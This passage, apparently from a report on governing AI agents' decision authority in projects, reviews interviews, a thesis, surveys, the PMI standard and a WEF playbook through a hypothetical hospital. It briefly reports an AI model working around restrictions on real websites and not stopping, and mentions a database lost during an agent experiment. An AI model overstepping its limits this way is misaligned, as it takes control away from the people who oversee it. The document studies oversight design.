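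Better models have not removed the problem. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. A restriction that an agent can work around depends largely on the agent's compliance.

The hospital will have freezes of its own, for example in the fortnight before the records system goes live. Whoever runs the ordering system should withdraw the AI agent's login for those two weeks and check that it no longer works, because the committee should not rely on telling the agent to stop. The supplier should also reject orders dated within the freeze, in case someone restores the login too early.

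### Which cases become public

Most of these cases are known because somebody wanted to publicise them. Rama was promoting his government, and Brojka considers the announcements about Diella close to public relations. Samruk-Kazyna presented SKAI at a technology forum. Anthropic sells the model that ran its shop, and even an entertaining failure is good publicity for the company. ITPro's account of the analyst trial relies mainly on a vice president at eSentire. Lemkin was posting about his experiment to a large following when the database disappeared.

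Failures at private companies are harder to find. A company whose AI purchasing agent overpaid a supplier by £200,000 would have little reason to announce it, and might settle quietly with the agent's vendor. Routine successes also go unreported. No newspaper would cover an AI agent that approved form fields correctly for three years. The published cases can therefore show how an arrangement fails, but not how often, and a hospital that judged the risk from news stories could overestimate or underestimate it.

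Company logs are better for measuring frequency, but they only cover what happens inside the product. Anthropic can count how often people let Claude Code act without asking. It usually can't see whether the person who changed the setting had the authority to, or whether their employer later had to fix the result.

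## Surveys, interviews and professional standards

News stories and company logs cover only the organisations that published them. Researchers can also ask managers which decisions they let AI make, and professional bodies publish guidance on which ones managers should delegate. Managers may describe their own companies too favourably, and guidance need not match practice, but the answers and the guidance both show how organisations are trying to divide decisions between people and AI.

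### Sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk

MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI* draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine global companies in 2025 and 2026. MIT CISR is a research centre at MIT's business school, funded by member companies. The researchers sort decisions by ambiguity (how far the data leave room for more than one reasonable answer) and risk (how much damage a wrong answer would do and how hard it would be to undo). The table adds examples from the hospital project.

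| Kind of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Who does what | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | AI decides, and a human process owner watches for patterns | A £6,000 change that adds fields to an admission form |
| Consequential | Low | High | People set limits first and handle exceptions, and a named risk owner can change the system | A £6,000 change to a prescribing screen |
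| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI define the task together, and people watch the results | A £6,000 report whose value to the clinic is a matter of opinion |
| Strategic | High | High | Executives define the question and learn from the outcome, and AI supports the work in between | Choosing the supplier for a £3m contract, or approving the next stage |

A £6,000 change can fall into three of the four rows, depending on what it alters. The row for a supplier choice can also vary. Reordering cables under an existing contract is routine, and even in a £3m tender, applying the published weights to the scores is arithmetic, though giving the scores involves ambiguity. A stage gate stays in the bottom row because people can agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the next stage is worth the money.

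The main example in the interviews is One NZ, a New Zealand telecoms company that was using more than fifty AI agents in early 2026. Its agents may upgrade a customer's plan or open a support ticket, within limits that the company's leaders set. One rule is that the company must never get a price wrong for a customer. When the network is short of capacity, an AI agent recommends how to manage the power, but people decide, because the choice trades reliability against cost. Every agent must have a named business owner before One NZ deploys it. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles accounts, and a finance leader in the AI team looked after it day to day. This division is sensible because the person who answers for the agent can also stop it.

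The scheme has two gaps for projects. First, MIT CISR divides each decision into framing, acting and learning, and "acting" covers everything from gathering information to authorising the result. The advice that AI should support the acting at a stage gate therefore leaves unclear whether it may authorise anything, although the One NZ example suggests that it may not. Second, the scheme defines risk by financial, operational or reputational impact, so a wrong default dose would count mainly through the harm it did to the hospital. Because setting the dose is a well-defined decision, it would also sit in the same row as a phone-plan upgrade. The hospital should also ask whom a mistake would hurt.

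The evidence comes from people who run AI programmes, such as chief information officers and chief AI officers. One NZ approved the material about itself. One NZ's agents resolve more than 60% of customer questions in its app, but the researchers don't report what share of those answers were wrong.

### A written record of each delegation

In *Governing Delegated Authority in Agentic AI*, a master's thesis at the University of Groningen, Buiting (2026) studied CGI Netherlands, part of a large IT consulting company. CGI had principles for responsible AI, a risk matrix and several governance councils. Practitioners told Buiting that these were useful starting points but did not settle what a system should be allowed to do or when it should involve a person. Developers and project teams decided these things through their design choices. Buiting calls this "implicit delegation".

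The authority delegated to an AI system tends to grow after launch. CGI did most of its reviews before deployment, but teams kept adding functions afterwards. Holmström's billing department drifted in the same way, and the CGI case shows that this can happen even in a company with mature governance. One interviewee described the human role as standing outside the loop and watching it.

Buiting's remedy is a record with a version number for each system. It contains:

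- the reasons and evidence for the delegation
- the outer boundary of what the organisation would consider delegating
- the actions the system may take, those it must refer to a person, and those it may never take
- what the organisation will monitor, and what happens when something goes wrong
- every later change, with what prompted it

The record separates changes that widen a system's authority from changes that don't. The hospital's AI agent has the same authority if it starts writing clearer reasons, but if someone connects it to the payment system, it can do something the steering committee never considered, and the committee has to decide again. Buiting also makes monitoring a condition of delegation, so the system should not have authority over kinds of action that nobody can observe.

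Nobody has run the scheme on a live system. Buiting used its central idea to re-examine a planned documentation workflow with four AI agents and found that some limits were missing for each agent. On a questionnaire with a 1-to-5 scale, six consultants rated their familiarity with AI agents at 4.8, but the readiness of current processes to govern them at 2.7 and the clarity of accountability for unapproved AI decisions at 2.8. Three people attended the discussion session, and one said that such a framework "should have been created three years ago".

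Buiting's more useful result is a list of nine functions needed to support the record. CGI had six of them in part. The three it lacked were the ones closest to the AI system: writing the specification for each deployment, monitoring whether the system stays within its authority, and approving the delegation itself. CGI employed consultants, operations staff and approvers, but none of them had these jobs. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of one company. Still, even if the hospital wrote a perfect record, it would be out of date within months unless updating it was part of somebody's job.

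### What project professionals expect

Surveys usually cover more people than interviews, in less depth. *Project Business in the Age of AI* (Wagner, Mihaljević and Galgenmüller, 2026) reports a survey of project professionals in Germany, conducted for Alma Mater Europaea University with support from GPM, the German project management association. The researchers recruited through GPM's newsletter and LinkedIn, reached about 2,500 people and kept 300 responses. Respondents averaged 18 years of experience.

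In the survey, 271 people estimated how far AI would replace management tasks in project business. Their average estimates were 22.2% for 2025, 51.6% for 2030 and 63.5% for 2035. The estimates for 2030 varied widely. No ten-point band received more than a fifth of the answers, and at least 33 people chose each of the six bands between 21% and 80%.

The question covered how much AI would replace, but not which tasks. Wagner and colleagues interpret the answers to mean that AI will take over routine work while people keep judgement and leadership. That is plausible, and 59% of respondents rejected the idea that traditional project skills will matter less, but the replacement percentages do not show it. They also provide little information about authority, because an AI system could write every status report without deciding anything, or have the authority to approve a change while replacing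 only about a minute's work.

Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may lean towards people interested in AI. The survey's wording may also favour AI, since one statement read "I intend to apply even more AI to PM in the future". That statement scored 6.0 out of 7, whereas the organisational and technical conditions for using AI scored 4.3. Respondents can report an intention without acting on it, and only 16% of them held the steering roles, such as sponsor or committee member, that would normally grant an AI system authority.

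Vendors' surveys need more caution. *AI Adoption in Project Management* (PM Global, 2026) reports that 46% of project and portfolio professionals trust AI to operate without human oversight. The figure appears to come from Smartsheet, which sells project software and benefits if managers feel they are falling behind. Trust is also different from permission, since people may trust an AI agent that needs approval for every action or distrust one that their employer already lets act without it. Similarly, Buiting cites an industry security report on organisations' plans and how prepared they felt. Most planned to put AI agents into business functions, but only 29% felt prepared to secure them.

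To measure practice, a survey would have to ask about a specific action in a recent period, for example "In the last month, did an AI system in your organisation place an order that nobody had approved?" A head of IT might still not know the answer. Anthropic's logs of what AI agents did are better evidence than any of these surveys, although they cover only one company's models.

Self-reported benefits have a similar weakness. The University of Southampton reports that 61% of professionals say AI has improved their decision processes. People who have adopted a tool are poor judges of whether their decisions improved, because they never see what they would have decided without it.

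### What professional bodies ask for

The Project Management Institute (PMI), a professional body based in the United States, published the first global standard for AI in project work on 9 June 2026. PMI's *The Standard for Artificial Intelligence in Portfolio, Program and Project Management* (2026) runs to 275 pages and has the approval of ANSI, the American standards organisation. It covers AI as a tool for running projects and AI as the thing a project delivers. Its eight principles concern strategic value, risk, governance and compliance, people and culture, ethics and professional responsibility, stakeholder engagement, optimisation and innovation, and data quality. Five "performance domains" turn these into areas of work. For the hospital's AI agent, they might involve the following:

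- **Managing stakeholder expectations:** telling the wards what the agent decides and how to appeal
- **Defining the scope for AI:** listing the kinds of request it may settle
- **Designing for quality and reliability:** testing it on last year's requests
- **Executing strategic goals:** checking that faster approvals actually help the wards
- **Managing risks and uncertainties:** capping its spending and sampling its approvals

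In *The New AI Standard*, written for PMI, Walch (2026) argues that AI can inform decisions but people must interpret its output and remain accountable for the consequences, because AI cannot fully take account of an organisation's culture, stakeholders or long-term trade-offs. That reason may weaken as AI systems improve, but the problem of imposing consequences on them does not depend on how well they perform.

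PMI's position on human review is less clear. PMI (2026) announced a standard built around "human-in-the-loop oversight at every stage". "Every stage" could mean every decision, in which case the project manager must approve all 400 small changes. It could also mean every phase in the life of an AI system. Pirozzi (2026), in *On the First Global Standard for Artificial Intelligence in Project Management*, lists seven of these phases, from planning to retirement. The second reading is more likely. Walch advises setting clear points where human judgement is mandatory, which implies that it is not mandatory elsewhere. Pirozzi, who contributed to the standard, describes a continuum that begins with automating routine tasks. Trunin, in *The new PMI AI standard, chapter by chapter*, summarises the standard's introduction as keeping a person in the loop on consequential decisions, though his company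 sells software for this.

PMI mostly assumes that AI recommends and a person decides. Its summary of the standard refers to reviewing outputs, deciding what to escalate, and accepting or overriding recommendations. This helps project managers more when AI advises them than when an AI agent has already acted, for example by placing an order. Pirozzi expects that working without a recognised standard will become increasingly indefensible. PMI's standard is voluntary, so that depends on whether clients and auditors start asking for it.

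Other bodies are at earlier stages or have given less detail on who may make decisions. The International Project Management Association's *IPMA AI Codex* is a set of operational and ethical guidelines, which IPMA (2025) presents as a way to combine ethical integrity with practical efficiency. ISO's *Project, programme and portfolio management*, a proposed international standard on AI in projects, was still a draft for ISO's members to consider in June 2026. It is intended to advise organisations on what to consider when adopting AI, including security, bias and governance.

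In Britain, APM published *Digital transformation and the AI imperative in public and private sector projects*, a research report by Dacre, Baxter and colleagues (2025). A related APM article, *Is AI helping us make better decisions or just faster bad ones*, warns that project managers now face more data than people can absorb, up to 500 million data points a day on the largest projects. For the same reason, giving a reviewer the AI agent's full log, a common form of oversight, may make important entries harder to find even if it satisfies an auditor.

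### Widening authority in steps

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, goes furthest in setting out who should decide what. It calls for a written authorisation for each use of an AI agent, so an agent that works in two hospital departments needs two. Named people must be responsible for the agent's role and scope, the grant of authority, the acceptance of its risks, the supervision of its important actions, and the approval of any major change to it. The project manager might be responsible for role, scope and supervision, while the steering committee kept the power to grant authority. The playbook includes all three jobs that Buiting found missing at CGI.

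The authorisation divides actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. For each action with serious effects, it records whether anyone can reverse it, what check comes first, who approves it and where disputes go. Where there are too many actions for people to follow, the Forum accepts fixed software rules as checks, such as an ordering system that rejects anything above £10,000. It also recommends limits on the agent's running costs, since an agent that keeps retrying a failed task can run up a large bill without buying anything.

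When one AI agent calls on another, the second may do only what both have authority to do. Suppose the hospital's change agent can approve software and equipment up to £10,000, and it passes an order to a purchasing agent that can buy only software, up to £50,000. For that order, the purchasing agent can buy only software, up to £10,000. This rule stops authority from growing as agents delegate to one another. The Forum has no answer for cases where a hospital's buying agent and a supplier's selling agent work under conflicting limits, which it describes as an emerging problem.

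The agent gains authority only when it passes a "promotion gate", a level of evidence that the organisation fixes beforehand. The Forum leaves the level to each organisation. For example, if the steering committee required 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of the agent's approvals were wrong before raising its limit, the agent would need 149 thorough checks in a row without an error, or about 236 if one check found an error. If the project manager checked a quarter of the 340 requests a year that the agent settles itself, 149 checks would take 21 months, compared with a little over five months if she checked all of them.

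The playbook rests on working-group meetings, workshops and interviews, so it reflects what practitioners think works. The Forum does not report whether organisations that follow the playbook have fewer failures. Capgemini advises companies on this kind of work.

### Reviewing everything or grading by risk

Project managers would spend their weeks differently under a strict reading of PMI's "every stage" than under the Forum's promotion gates. The strongest argument for reviewing every request is that nobody has to sort the requests correctly beforehand. A graded scheme would have approved the £50 request to remove a temporary worker's access without review, but a person reading it might have noticed that it would end someone's job. Reviewing everything also makes clear who approved each change and needs no monitoring team, which suits a company like CGI that had nobody in the relevant jobs.

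Grading decisions by risk focuses reviewers' attention where mistakes would do the most harm. The Forum warns that frequent checkpoints turn into routine approvals when there are too many to read, and the experiments on human review support the concern. Tired reviewers also study some requests and skim others, but without anyone having decided which should get less attention. Organisations already set graded limits on what their staff may approve. A signature on every decision would not by itself count as meaningful involvement under British data protection law.

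The case for grading is stronger at 400 requests a year, provided that someone is assigned to check how requests are sorted. At 20 requests a year, reviewing them all takes about 13 hours, so the hospital shouldn't bother with grades. The hospital can also use the two approaches in sequence. If the project manager reviews everything for the first five months and records her own answer before she sees the agent's, the hospital will have the evidence it needs to decide which kinds of request to stop reviewing. One NZ does something similar. Its marketing teams review the customer lists that an AI agent draws up and may give it more freedom as their confidence grows. That confidence should come from counting errors, though, because people also become confident when nothing has gone visibly wrong.

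### What the delegation is for

Most of this guidance helps an organisation get ready for AI. Dacre (2026), in *AI readiness is not enough*, argues that project researchers and managers have concentrated on capability, adoption and performance, and have largely neglected the purpose AI should serve. Dacre starts from Industry 5.0, the idea that industry should serve people and the environment as well as efficiency. Suppose two hospitals have equally good data and equally well-trained staff, but one wants its AI agent to hold down spending and the other wants nurses to spend less time on forms. More preparation would not help either hospital choose between the supplier's settings, because the choice depends on its aim. The first should choose the stricter setting, which rejects more good requests, and the second should choose the looser one.

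Dacre also introduces "dual bounded rationality". Bounded rationality is the established idea that people decide with limited time, information and attention. Dacre argues that AI systems have limits too, because their abilities are uneven and users often can't see where they fail. A project manager who skims and an AI agent that has no access to the ward can therefore miss the same problem for different reasons. Dacre offers a way of thinking about AI in projects, not a procedure. The steering committee should write down the purpose before it sets the agent's limits, because otherwise it can't judge whether the limits are right. A clear purpose would not settle every dispute, since clinics and finance directors can share an aim and still disagree about a £4,000 report.

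Kocet and Vrečko (2026), in *From Traditional to AI-Augmented Project Management*, propose a framework for "AI-augmented project governance" that covers accountability, transparency and sustainability, but they leave testing it to later research. They describe traditional project management as assuming linear planning, human decisions and fixed governance arrangements. The last assumption causes the most immediate trouble at the hospital, because a scheme of delegation that the board reviews once a year will not keep up with a supplier that replaces the underlying model every few months.

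Project managers would then make fewer decisions themselves and spend more time on criteria, limits and tests, while still answering for the results. Wagner and colleagues similarly expect project professionals to move from administering projects to coordinating people and AI. Their respondents were less sure, averaging 4.0, the midpoint of a seven-point scale, when asked whether they felt clear about how their role would evolve.
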